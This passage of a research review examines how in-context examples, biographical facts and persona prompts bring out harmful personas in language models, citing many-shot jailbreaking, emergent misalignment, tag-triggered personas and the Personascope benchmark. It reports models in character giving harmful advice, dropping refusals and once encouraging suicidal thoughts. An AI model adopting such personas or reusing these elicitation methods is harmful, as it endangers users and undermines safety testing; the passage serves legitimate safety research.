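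For harmful requests, however, training roughly halved the ceiling, while the ceilings for common sense and logic went up. A general decline in learning from examples would not produce this combination, so training seems to have changed something specific to harmful requests besides their prior, perhaps by adding a refusal that applies whichever character is speaking. But the researchers recorded only the probability of one fixed opening phrase, so a trained model that complied in its own words would also appear to have a low ceiling. The comparison also includes everything Meta did after pre-training, not just safety training.

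### What a change in the prior alone looks like

The belief dynamics study by Bigelow and colleagues (November 2025, revised March 2026) includes no base model. It is useful here because the researchers deliberately moved the start of a curve and checked whether the rise stayed the same. They did this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs.

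Their equation adds a term for steering to the sum of prior odds and evidence:

log-odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^c

where b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, a is the effect of one unit of it, and γ × N^c is the evidence from N examples, with diminishing returns as before. Steering and examples go into separate terms and simply add up. If the equation is right, steering towards a persona slides the whole curve towards fewer examples, and steering away slides it towards more, while the evidence from a given set of examples stays the same.

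The researchers used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions in each set and "no" to the other half, so a model could not score well by agreeing with everything. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B between 0 and 128 examples. For each model and persona, they fitted the equation's four unknowns to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths.

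On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama (averaged over the five personas), 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. These correlations are impressive for an equation with four parameters, but they are easier to achieve than they sound because the models took up the personas quickly. Many of the 725 values therefore sit on a plateau near 100%, and any curve that rises at about the right place will match those. The correlations for the crossing point, which is harder to predict, were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. The held-out data came from steering strengths not used in the fitting. The researchers did not test whether the equation predicts what happens with more examples than it was fitted on.

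If safety training had changed only the prior, the curves of a base model and its trained version should differ as Bigelow and colleagues' steered and unsteered curves do, rising in the same way from different starting points. The fitted numbers for Llama 3.1 8B don't match this pattern well, for the reasons above. A cleaner test would measure a base model and several stages of its safety training at the same 25 example counts, and check whether a shift in b alone explains all the differences.

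Comparing personas within one model also requires separating the start from the rise. In Llama 3.1 8B, narcissism crossed over after more examples than the other four personas. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this happened because the narcissism questions carry a weaker signal of the persona, rather than because training had suppressed it more thoroughly. They note that steering also had less effect on narcissism, which a lower prior alone would not explain.

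The researchers picked datasets on which they expected models to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. That choice was sensible for studying the shape of a curve, but it means the results can't be used to estimate what share of bad personas come back this way. The equation also fits a task with no character in it, in which the examples swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more examples. A good fit could therefore mean only that the model is picking up a rule for answering questions, without adopting anybody's goals or beliefs. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, report that in this same persona setting a tuned model's internal state follows the accumulating evidence much as a Bayesian belief would, although a pretrained model has no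 known prior against which to check the match.

### Training can flatten the curve

Whether further training can slow the rise, and not just lower its starting point, depends partly on the training data. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were long prompts in which an assistant repeatedly insults the user or answers harmful questions, followed by a proper reply to the last message. The rest were ordinary conversations and a harmless pattern-completion task, which they included to preserve the model's ability to learn from context.

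Before this training, bad replies became steadily more likely as examples were added to the prompt. Afterwards, adding examples barely changed the likelihood of insults. The researchers also tested three sets of harmful questions. On the two sets from sources not used in training, more examples no longer made harmful replies more likely, and on one of these they made them less likely. On the set that matched the training data, harmful replies still became more likely with more examples, but less so than before. At the longest prompts the researchers could reliably fit, usually 48 examples, bad replies had nearly disappeared, and the model could still learn harmless tasks from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery contrast this with earlier work in which fine-tuning made bad replies less likely at the start but did not change how fast their likelihood rose as examples were added.

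So fine-tuning doesn't always leave the rise unchanged. Still, the researchers both trained and tested the model on very long runs of bad examples. The model may have learned that such a run is no guide to how it should reply, which is useful for security but doesn't require it to lose any of its ability to play the character. To find out whether it lost that ability, a tester would have to prompt for the same character with a written description or a gloomy conversation. If the persona came back just as easily, the flat curve would reflect a narrow change in how the model treats examples.

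A change in the rise may also have nothing to do with harm. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how strongly persona cues change the answers of base models and their trained versions, using 57 attributes. Across the pairs of models, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model. In the OLMo 3 family, fine-tuning on examples strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. Interpreting the rise therefore requires a harmless control persona, just as interpreting the crossing point does.

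### Newer models and a stricter question

Most of these curves come from small models that date from 2024 or earlier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder task in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. Their prompts gave examples of an assistant offering reckless advice about money or extreme sports, or repeating false beliefs, and then asked open-ended questions, mostly on other subjects. Another model judged whether the replies were misaligned. Bigelow and colleagues had asked only for more yes-or-no answers of the kind already in the prompt.

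GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies. This was a quick screen with 32 replies per condition, so it could have missed a true rate of up to about 9%, but even that is far below the near-certainty seen on the personality questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the open models whose crossing points Bigelow and colleagues had measured, gave misaligned replies here less than 3% of the time after eight examples. The much larger Qwen 2.5 72B gave none after 128. Many of these models refused or became incoherent when given long reckless contexts. The two studies used different examples, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a persona that is easy to reach on a quiz can be hard to reach in open conversation, even in models of the same family.

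Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was susceptible, but none of the equations above fits its curve. With financial advice, about 41% of its replies were misaligned after two examples and 40% after eight. The rate then dropped to 27% after sixteen and 8% after sixty-four, while refusals increased. Liu and colleagues warn that they used only one set of examples, so the decline could be due to the composition of the longer prompts rather than their length. If other sets show the same decline, a mixture of two characters with a fixed prior can't explain it, because more of the same evidence should never make the bad character less likely. Some other mechanism would have to take effect as examples are added, perhaps the kind of defence against many-example prompts that Miehling and colleagues suspected. A tester who used only sixty-four examples, expecting the worst case, would have rated this model as far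 safer than one who used only two.

The same study also shows that, for Gemini, how much evidence an example gives about the Assistant depends heavily on whether the prompt presents it as the Assistant's own behaviour. Liu and colleagues gave the model the same eight pieces of bad advice, word for word, either as an assistant's earlier answers, with a space for the next one, or as documents to consult. Presenting the advice as documents lowered the share of misaligned replies by 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports, to below 1% in both cases. When the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the documents, the share for finance rose to 68%. The same instruction with matching documents of sensible advice produced no misaligned replies, so the instruction alone was not enough to cause them.

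## How little context brings out a bad persona in current models?

The many-example prompts contained examples of the behaviour the researchers were looking for, such as insults, reckless advice or a psychopath's answers to a quiz. Some bad personas can appear without such examples, after only a few harmless facts about a notorious person's life.

### Harmless facts about notorious people

Kim, Berczi and Ududec put biographical facts into a model's context as ordinary turns of conversation, so that the model seems to have already described its own life. No single fact is objectionable, but together they point to one person. As facts were added, the share of answers in which the model identified itself as that person rose along an S-shaped curve, with the crossing points given earlier, at 3 to 10 facts. The models also began to answer unrelated questions as the person would. For harmful figures,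 up to 80% of these answers expressed the figure's characteristic views. The models also fully adopted harmless figures, but then gave almost no misaligned answers.

A model can take on another identity without its answers becoming harmful, and the harm comes from what the model has learned about the particular person. Harmless figures who are as famous as the harmful ones can also serve as the controls needed to measure safety training.

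*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 harmful and 20 harmless characters on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. With 32 facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as the character in 93% of answers for the harmful characters and 97% for the harmless ones. On a scale where 100 is safest, its answers to questions about power and ethics averaged 11 for the harmful characters and 90 for the harmless ones.

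The small gap in adoption is weak evidence that safety training did little to single out villains. With 32 facts, the model is probably far up the curve, where even a hundredfold cut in prior odds barely changes adoption, as with Corvin's ten sample answers. The facts in this test could also include the character's name, which leaves the model less to infer. And Gautam and colleagues collected only six answers about identity per character, so the 50% they report for Hitler, the lowest of all 44, means three answers out of six. Comparing the two groups' crossing points would be more informative.

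An earlier post by Berczi, Kim and others, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gives fuller curves for facts about Hitler. At each number of facts, the researchers asked five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth, and five open questions, such as what the speaker would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times, in separate conversations, and had another model score the open answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

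Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler more than 50% of the time once it had about six facts, and almost every time by fifteen. In their summary, the researchers report that its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, but they also describe the score as only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 levelled off at identifying itself as Hitler about 90% of the time, while its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

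How far the alignment score falls also depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to about 74, less than half the drop given in the summary. Hitler's views made little difference to the answers to many of the added questions, especially those about AI and society. A persona's alignment score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of questions.

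Of the three models compared, Llama took on this persona fastest, followed by Qwen3 Next 80B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B resisted most. Without a harmless figure tested on all three, this ranking is weak evidence about their safety training. Models don't always take on harmless figures more easily, though. Even after 32 facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt, only 40% to 60% of responses related to the presidents.

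Berczi and colleagues plan to develop a test that developers could run before releasing a model, which would measure how many harmless examples it takes to bring out a bad persona. They call it a mode-reachability evaluation. They accept that the models are largely role-playing when they respond to these examples, which affects how to interpret the test's results. Developers couldn't rely on content filters to catch these prompts. Kim and colleagues report that filters flagged 3% of inputs with accumulated facts, compared with 24% to 33% of inputs that directly asked for the same persona.

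### Characters the model has never heard of

The method fails when the facts don't describe a particular person. It failed with the facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, although fine-tuning on bird names had produced a persona.

Fame also affects how readily a model adopts a human persona. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B facts about fifteen historical personas. On average, the model adopted the persona in 10% of answers after six facts, 25% after ten and 50% after thirty-two. Almost no individual persona crossed 50% at about thirty-two facts, because the model adopted the more famous characters in 80% to 100% of answers and some obscure ones never. Five of the fifteen were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, rather than real people. If the model never adopted those five, the other ten must have averaged about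 76%.

Llama could play the obscure characters but could not identify them from the facts alone. When the researchers described each persona in the model's instructions, it adopted all fifteen every time.

This seriously limits the use of biographical facts to measure safety training. Evidence can only favour a hypothesis that the model already has. Corvin appears in no book, so facts about his birthplace and favourite music would never bring him out, even in a model with no safety training. His crossing point would be infinite whether or not training had removed the disposition to swindle people. The same problem applies to an Assistant that deceives its developers, which has no birthplace or favourite composer. A model trained on more biographies might also look less safe than one trained on fewer, because it recognises more villains.

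### Bad examples on one subject

Examples of bad behavior can bring out a bad persona even without biographical details. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put 16 examples of bad advice on one subject (medicine, finance or extreme sports) into the prompt. They then asked up to 48 open questions, leaving out those on the same subject as the examples, so that a model that had only learned to give bad financial advice would not count as broadly misaligned. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

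Without examples, the eleven models gave essentially no misaligned answers. With 16 examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, three other Gemini models 10% to 13%, the two Grok models about 6%, and the Kimi and Qwen models between 0% and 2%.

The examples didn't have to be harmful. When the researchers replaced the bad advice with common false beliefs, such as that the colour red angers bulls, eight of nine models still gave some misaligned answers. After two such examples, Gemini 3 Pro suggested gambling one's savings at a casino when asked for quick ways to make money. Its rate of misaligned answers rose as the number of examples increased from 2 to 32, and Kimi K2 Thinking's rose more gently. But when Liu and colleagues used reckless financial advice, the rate for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro fell after eight examples, so more examples don't always have a stronger effect,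 even within one family of models.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the kind of falsehood in the examples. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 33% of the time after examples built on conspiracy theories, 21% after dangerous advice and 3% after errors of logic. Grok 4 showed the same order, with rates of 13%, 6% and 0%. This may be because a conspiracy theorist is a more recognisable sort of person than someone who denies that all positive numbers are positive. Afonin and colleagues caution that the boundaries between these categories are fuzzy. Still, a tester who used only the most dangerous-looking examples would have missed the highest rate.

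Fine-tuning on insecure code made models broadly misaligned in work by Betley and colleagues, but putting even 64 examples of it in the context did not. Qwen3 Max responded to a question about a hangover by writing a web application. The researchers suspect that the examples looked too different from the questions, so the models learned the format but not the character.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In nine comparisons within the same model family, the larger model had a clearly higher rate in five and a lower rate in only one. This may be another case of capable models learning more from the same context. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. The two models that the researchers could test with reasoning switched on and off had slightly higher rates with it on, though the difference was within the margin of error.

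The true rates may be higher than these. Two of the researchers judged 136 answers themselves. The judge model had missed more than a third of the answers that either of them considered misaligned, and it had produced at most one false positive.

### A bad character or a pattern to complete?

Afonin and colleagues propose that the misbehaviour comes from a conflict between giving safe answers and following the pattern in the context, both of which models learn in training. They examined reasoning texts from misaligned answers and found that 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. When asked about scuba diving in the sea without training, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that warnings would break the pattern of wrong answers, then answered that nothing bad would happen.

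If this account is right, telling a model which aim takes priority should change its behaviour. The researchers added a short instruction to the start of prompts that contained 16 false but harmless answers, with these results:

| Model | Misaligned answers, no instruction | Told to prioritise safety | Told to prioritise the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
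| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The rates moved as predicted, except that Grok 4 did not get worse when told to follow the context. I'd expect similar results from any model that obeys instructions, whatever caused its misbehaviour, so these results are weak evidence for the proposed conflict.

The reasoning texts are better evidence, but they suggest that the models often treated continuing to give wrong answers as their task. A harmless person asked to fail a quiz on purpose would also give dangerous answers to any medical questions.

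Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this reading. The contrast they found between behaviour to continue and documents to consult held for new sets of examples, unseen questions and several prompt layouts. A high rate may therefore reflect how readily a model continues patterns of any kind. Testing a harmless pattern, such as answering every question in the style of a sea captain, would show how much of the rate comes from this.

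### Yes and no

A persona can also affect a model's answers to nonsense questions. In *I am large, I contain multitudes*, researchers prompted a model to be either well behaved or misaligned on one safety topic and had it answer questions on that topic. They then asked it nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami, and recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. These leanings differed enough between the two personas to identify which one the model had been given.

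Next, they picked the questions that best separated the personas and put only those questions and their yes-or-no answers into a new context. In most cases, the model assigned relatively more probability to unsafe advice when the answers came from a misaligned persona than when the same questions were answered at random.

This effect depends on the model and the prompt. Mistral Small 24B showed it across all the safety topics, but in Llama 3.1 8B only the answers collected after medical advice had a robust effect on every topic. When the researchers removed the original persona prompt and kept only the dangerous advice before the nonsense questions, the effect in Mistral reversed. They suggest that the unexplained advice had put the model into a defensive persona, which it then passed on instead of the original one.

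The experiment shows that text can be evidence of a persona even when it has no visible connection to it. But the researchers selected the questions for how much they revealed, so a random list of nonsense answers might not bring out a bad persona.

### Descriptions and ordinary conversations

Describing a character takes less effort than collecting examples and often works better. Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,100 combinations of a persona description and a harmful question, drawn from an existing dataset and covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the descriptions.

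Even if the same model had the highest rate before the description was added and the lowest rate after, its odds of a harmful answer rose by a factor of about 40, a large effect for a single instruction. But the dataset consists of personas likely to comply with harmful requests, so these rates apply to descriptions of such personas, not to descriptions in general.

To see how models behave when no one is trying to bring out another persona, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and tracked how far each tested model's activations moved from those of the default Assistant. The activations stayed close to the Assistant's when the models helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about the nature and self-awareness of AI. All three tested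 models drifted this way, whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. This drift therefore doesn't look like the steady accumulation of evidence in the formulas above. A single confession or philosophical challenge may matter more than the number of turns before it, although what users say also depends on the earlier conversation. Drifting away from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself, but in one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

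Models keep their usual Assistant persona less reliably in much longer coding sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of a real 1,242-turn coding session at several points and asked 23 models unrelated questions about themselves. In 17 models, the answers sounded less like the usual Assistant than after meaningless filler of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model might name Python as its favourite language instead of saying that it has no preferences. The change was often present at the earliest point they measured, and shuffled or unrelated sessions caused a similar change.

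Of all these contexts, the coding sessions have the least to do with any persona, yet they still changed how most of the models spoke. But Ding and colleagues measured changes in manner, such as a fondness for Python, rather than bad character. Long conversations can also return a model to its default. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas assigned at the start faded over long dialogues. Their example is a Gemma 3 model that had lost its persona by the end of a goal-oriented conversation.

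### How arbitrary were the contexts?

The contexts that most reliably bring out harmful personas are also the most carefully chosen. Persona descriptions name the character. Biographical facts are more varied, and a random selection from a list is enough, but someone first has to compile that list about one notorious person. A user who happens to share a dictator's birthplace and taste in music is unlikely to supply the other facts by accident.

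Mixed examples are closer to real use, where a document or chat history might contain some errors among mostly sound material. Afonin and colleagues tested such mixes by replacing some of the 16 false answers with true ones. Replacing four cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 8%, and replacing half cut it to under 2%. This is roughly what we would expect if true answers count as evidence for the ordinary Assistant. With two false answers and fourteen true ones, Gemini's rate was still about 1%, while Kimi K2 Thinking gave no misaligned answers.

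The evidence so far supports the claim that a small amount of well-chosen context can bring out a harmful persona in many models, but not the broader claim about arbitrary context. Unselected context mostly changes their manner or produces harm at low rates. This finding about unselected context is much less certain, because the studies of long, natural conversations mainly measured tone and activations. Asking models the 48 open questions at different points in the donated coding sessions would directly estimate how often ordinary work leads to harmful answers.

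## Does a model that speaks as a bad character also act like one?

Kim and colleagues found their crossing points by counting answers in which a model identified itself as a particular person. A model can claim to be that person and still refuse to help with anything the person was notorious for. If it does refuse, how easily it takes on the name is poor evidence about whether safety training removed the harmful behavior.

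In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of tests that scores identity adoption and value drift separately, each from 0 to 1. Identity adoption is how fully a model claims to be a character, speaks in its voice and keeps this up under pressure. Value drift is how far the model's answers to questions about harm and ethics move from its default answers.

### How Personascope works

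A tester chooses a model, a persona and a way of bringing the persona out, then tests the combination on 30 items. Each item is a short prompt or conversation with a written rubric. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorts each reply into one of the rubric's categories. The item's score is the share of replies that fall in the target category.

The identity score combines five measures: how often the model introduces itself as the persona, how often it avoids saying it is an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a part, whether it stays in the role when asked to step out, and whether it puts the persona ahead of the Assistant.

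Value drift has six components. Three concern harmful requests: how much less often the model refuses them, how often it takes up such a request in the persona's voice, and whether its resistance weakens over a nine-turn conversation. Two are based on its answers to open questions about power and ethics, such as what society should do about people who can't contribute economically. The sixth is whether the character claims knowledge it could not have. For instance, after the model writes some Python as Voldemort, the tester asks whether there are limits to what he knows about the language. The other items, which include personality questionnaires, don't count towards either score.

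Berczi and colleagues tested Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a harmless control, Marie Curie on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They brought out each persona in four ways: with a two-sentence system prompt, with 4 biographical facts in the context, with 32 such facts, and with 48 examples arranged so that the persona should answer only when a question carries a special tag. For Voldemort and Stalin, they also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on biographical facts, once with such tags and once without, which brought the total to 52 combinations of persona, method and model.

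### Four versions of Voldemort

GPT-4.1 claimed to be Voldemort in nearly the same words under four different methods. Its other answers varied widely:

| Method | Identity adoption | Value drift | A reply on how a leader could silence critical journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refused |
| Fine-tuning, persona tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggested legal and institutional pressure |
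| Fine-tuning, no tag | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggested finding compromising secrets |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggested turning the public against them, in Voldemort's voice |

The version with 32 facts scored only 0.48 on identity because it gave the name readily but dropped the persona under pressure. The last column shows only one reply from each version, so those replies may not be typical. The tagged version gave harmful advice where the version with 32 facts refused, yet the two have the same value drift over all the questions.

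The system prompt took the least effort and produced the most drift, though the amount depended on its wording. The original prompt told GPT-4.1 to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer all later questions in character. Three rewordings that kept some form of this instruction gave value drift between 0.56 and 0.66. With a prompt containing only the statement that the model was Lord Voldemort, identity adoption was still 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. So most of the drift came from the instruction to answer in character.

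Biographical facts can affect a model more than the 0.09 indicates. Kim and colleagues found a much larger effect from facts alone, but they counted characteristic opinions. By contrast, half of Personascope's value-drift components depend on harmful requests, which a model may refuse in any persona.

### Names without values

In most of the 52 combinations, identity adoption was higher than value drift, often by a wide margin. This is unsurprising for Curie, but Berczi and colleagues also tested two less reassuring personas that they had not designed.

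One was Thor, a self-described AI that "exposes threats to the AI community". Models had taken on this persona spontaneously in a UK AI Security Institute study of reward hacking, in which they learned to earn high scores by cheating. Berczi and colleagues brought Thor back in one of those models with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor in all eight answers but soon slipped back into the Assistant's manner, so its identity score was 0.51. The other persona, Spiral, is a mystical voice that users had found in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A short seed text brought it out with an identity score of 0.81.

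Thor and Spiral both refused all 40 harmful requests, but only five of those requests were different and the rest were repeats, so this is weaker evidence than refusing 40 different requests would be. On one set of open questions, where 100 is the most aligned, Thor scored 75, Spiral scored 96, and the deepest version of Voldemort scored 28.

Models' self-descriptions also fail to match their behavior in tests that don't involve bad characters. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology experiments. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on whether it gave in when a user disagreed with it about a moral dilemma. Agreeable people might be expected to give in more.

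A test that relies on asking "who are you?" will therefore overstate how shallow safety training is. After 32 facts, GPT-4.1 kept most of its refusals and ethical answers, but this test would record it as having become Voldemort, and a tester might conclude that so little text had undone its training. The same test would also count Spiral, and even Curie, as failures of training.

The identity test never missed harm in Berczi and colleagues' data: no combination scored low on identity adoption and high on value drift. If this holds generally, a model that keeps its own name is probably safe from this kind of harm, and testers could use the identity questions, which are easy to run, to decide where to look more closely.

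There are reasons to doubt that harmful behavior depends on the model adopting a persona. All the methods gave the model a persona, so they were unlikely to produce harm without one. Two of the six value-drift components also require the model to answer in the persona's voice, which makes a high score harder to reach without a persona. Afonin and colleagues put bad advice into prompts without attributing it to anyone in particular, and it still made some models give harmful answers on other subjects.

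Fine-tuned models provide a clearer counterexample. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, five on different kinds of bad advice and one on insecure code. They then asked each copy whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The copies trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65%, 92% and 97% of 350 questions. Personas that come from a prompt may still not combine an aligned self-description with harmful answers, but these results show that a reassuring self-description isn't a reliable safety test.

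### Why Claude's low score is hard to read

With a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an identity score of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude rarely refused to answer the identity questions, but it usually answered as itself. When the prompt told it to be Voldemort, it identified as him 43% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is a likely explanation.

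However, a model scores higher on three of the five identity measures if it denies being an AI, doesn't admit to performing, or stays in the role after someone sincerely asks it to stop. A model that played Voldemort enthusiastically but responded honestly to such a request would lose points on all three. Claude also adopted all four personas only shallowly, including Curie, so its low score reflects a reluctance to become anyone else at least as much as any resistance to villains.

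Some models have particular trouble playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used a language model to deduct points for departures from the character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the best at playing flawed but good characters, but scored 0.48 points lower on selfish ones. The models often replaced scheming with crude aggression. A low score on a villain can therefore mean that the model plays the part badly, and a model that imitates a manipulator poorly may still give harmful advice.

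### How firm are the numbers?

Most combinations had only eight samples per question. Berczi and colleagues raised this to 32 for the four versions of Voldemort and found the scores reasonably stable. Their confidence intervals cover variation between sampled answers, but not variation from repeating the fine-tuning or rewording the prompt. The bare-name result shows how much rewording can matter.

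GPT-4.1 judged all the answers, including its own. As a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the four versions of Voldemort. The identity scores moved by no more than 0.01. Value drift for the system prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the order of the methods stayed the same apart from the tie between the two lowest. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one persona on one model.

Several early findings also did not hold up when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones. The tagged, fine-tuned model's score on a probe that began by asking it to step out of character fell from 0.80 to 0.00. The rate at which models with a tagged persona acknowledged playing a part fell from 0.95 to 0.45. A model that goes along with a persona may well go along with a leading question about it too. The published scores use the open questions, but some of the most vivid quotations in the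 accompanying collection come from the leading ones.

In one published example, a model playing Voldemort refuses a request about dangerous chemistry early in a conversation, then gives advice on suppressing the press several turns later. Berczi and colleagues present this as a boundary eroding over time, but the second request is milder than the first, and the model might have answered it at the start.

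### Is the model only playing along?

A reader who tried to reproduce *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* suspected that the original results came from role-play or from following an implied instruction. That would make them weak evidence about which characters training had left in place, and the same objection applies to every experiment with biographical facts. The reader gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen questions and answers about Hitler's life. In the replies quoted, the model wrote that someone seemed to be piecing together a profile of a person, and it discussed that person's likely views on gender without adopting them.

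The model wasn't even playing the part in these replies, possibly because the reader put all the questions and answers into a single user message instead of presenting the answers as the model's own earlier turns. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of difference matters a great deal.

Berczi accepted most of the objection, replying that the models recognise that the user wants them to take on someone's persona and work out who it is, so adoption from examples in the context "is largely role-play". But many models then behave as that person would, as fine-tuned models do. The only difference may be whether the model is in some sense aware that it is acting. Berczi added that early experiments suggest fine-tuned personas are less of an act, and that the team was unsure where role-play ends. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* also mentions initial signs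 that some answers show awareness of an imitation and others show none.

The reply is right that a model can be playing a role and still behave harmfully, but it doesn't establish whether anything changes inside the model besides its choice of words.

### Does a role-playing model treat its false claims as true?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such a change with historical figures, because it is easier to say what Charles Darwin would have believed about physics than what Voldemort would. In 1882 Darwin would have accepted the false claim that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, but rejected the false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If role-play changes what a model treats as true, claims like the first, but not the second, should start to look true inside the model.

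The researchers examined the model's internals with a truth probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements and set its scale so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. To test behaviour, they presented one of the persona's false beliefs as something the model had said, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they checked whether it would reason from the claim when answering a related question.

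They compared several kinds of persona across fifteen historical figures and types. The lighter ones came from system prompts, biographical facts and fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. A heavier method, Open Character Training, trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on its reflections about itself. For contrast, they included models with emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow from narrow bad training, as it did with insecure code. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

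| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims in the first two rows are the persona's outdated beliefs. In the emergent misalignment row, the shift column covers statements that deny atrocities or praise the people behind them, while the other two columns cover a wider range of claims.

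Personas created by context alone stood by their outdated beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned ones. Prompting lowered the probe's scores for the persona's own false beliefs less than for other falsehoods, but the probe still did not score those beliefs as true. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play mostly changes what the model says, while emergent misalignment also changes what it represents as true.

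The fine-tuned Darwin often backed down without dropping the role. When challenged about the aether, he admitted that he was no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently. That could be good acting, since the persona's description called Darwin modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty alone would not explain why the fine-tuned personas defended their era's true beliefs 65% of the time and its outdated ones only 14% of the time.

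The researchers acknowledge that a probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to anything like belief. Its scores do agree weakly with behaviour. The fine-tuned models were more likely to defend claims that it scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.2.

How often a persona appears is also a poor guide to how deeply it affects the model. The system prompts that made Llama adopt all fifteen historical personas hardly changed what it represented as true. The emergently misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, but it stood by more than half of the false claims that the researchers gave it.

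Still, a villain can do harm without having false beliefs. Iago knows that Desdemona is innocent, and the harm comes from what he wants. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the choices that Google's Gemma 3 27B made between pairs of tasks in its default persona. They then gave the model 500 harmful tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. As the Assistant, the model had an internal preference score 4.5 points higher for the harmless tasks on the probe's scale. Under a prompt for an evil persona, the score was 1.2 points higher for the harmful tasks. A separate model that only encoded the text of the same conversations showed no such reversal.

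So a prompted villain may represent the facts much as the Assistant does, while the signal associated with its choices shifts towards harm. If so, it is less reassuring to say the model is "only pretending". However, the two studies used different models and very different personas, and nobody has yet run both probes on the same prompted villain.

### Whether role-play should count

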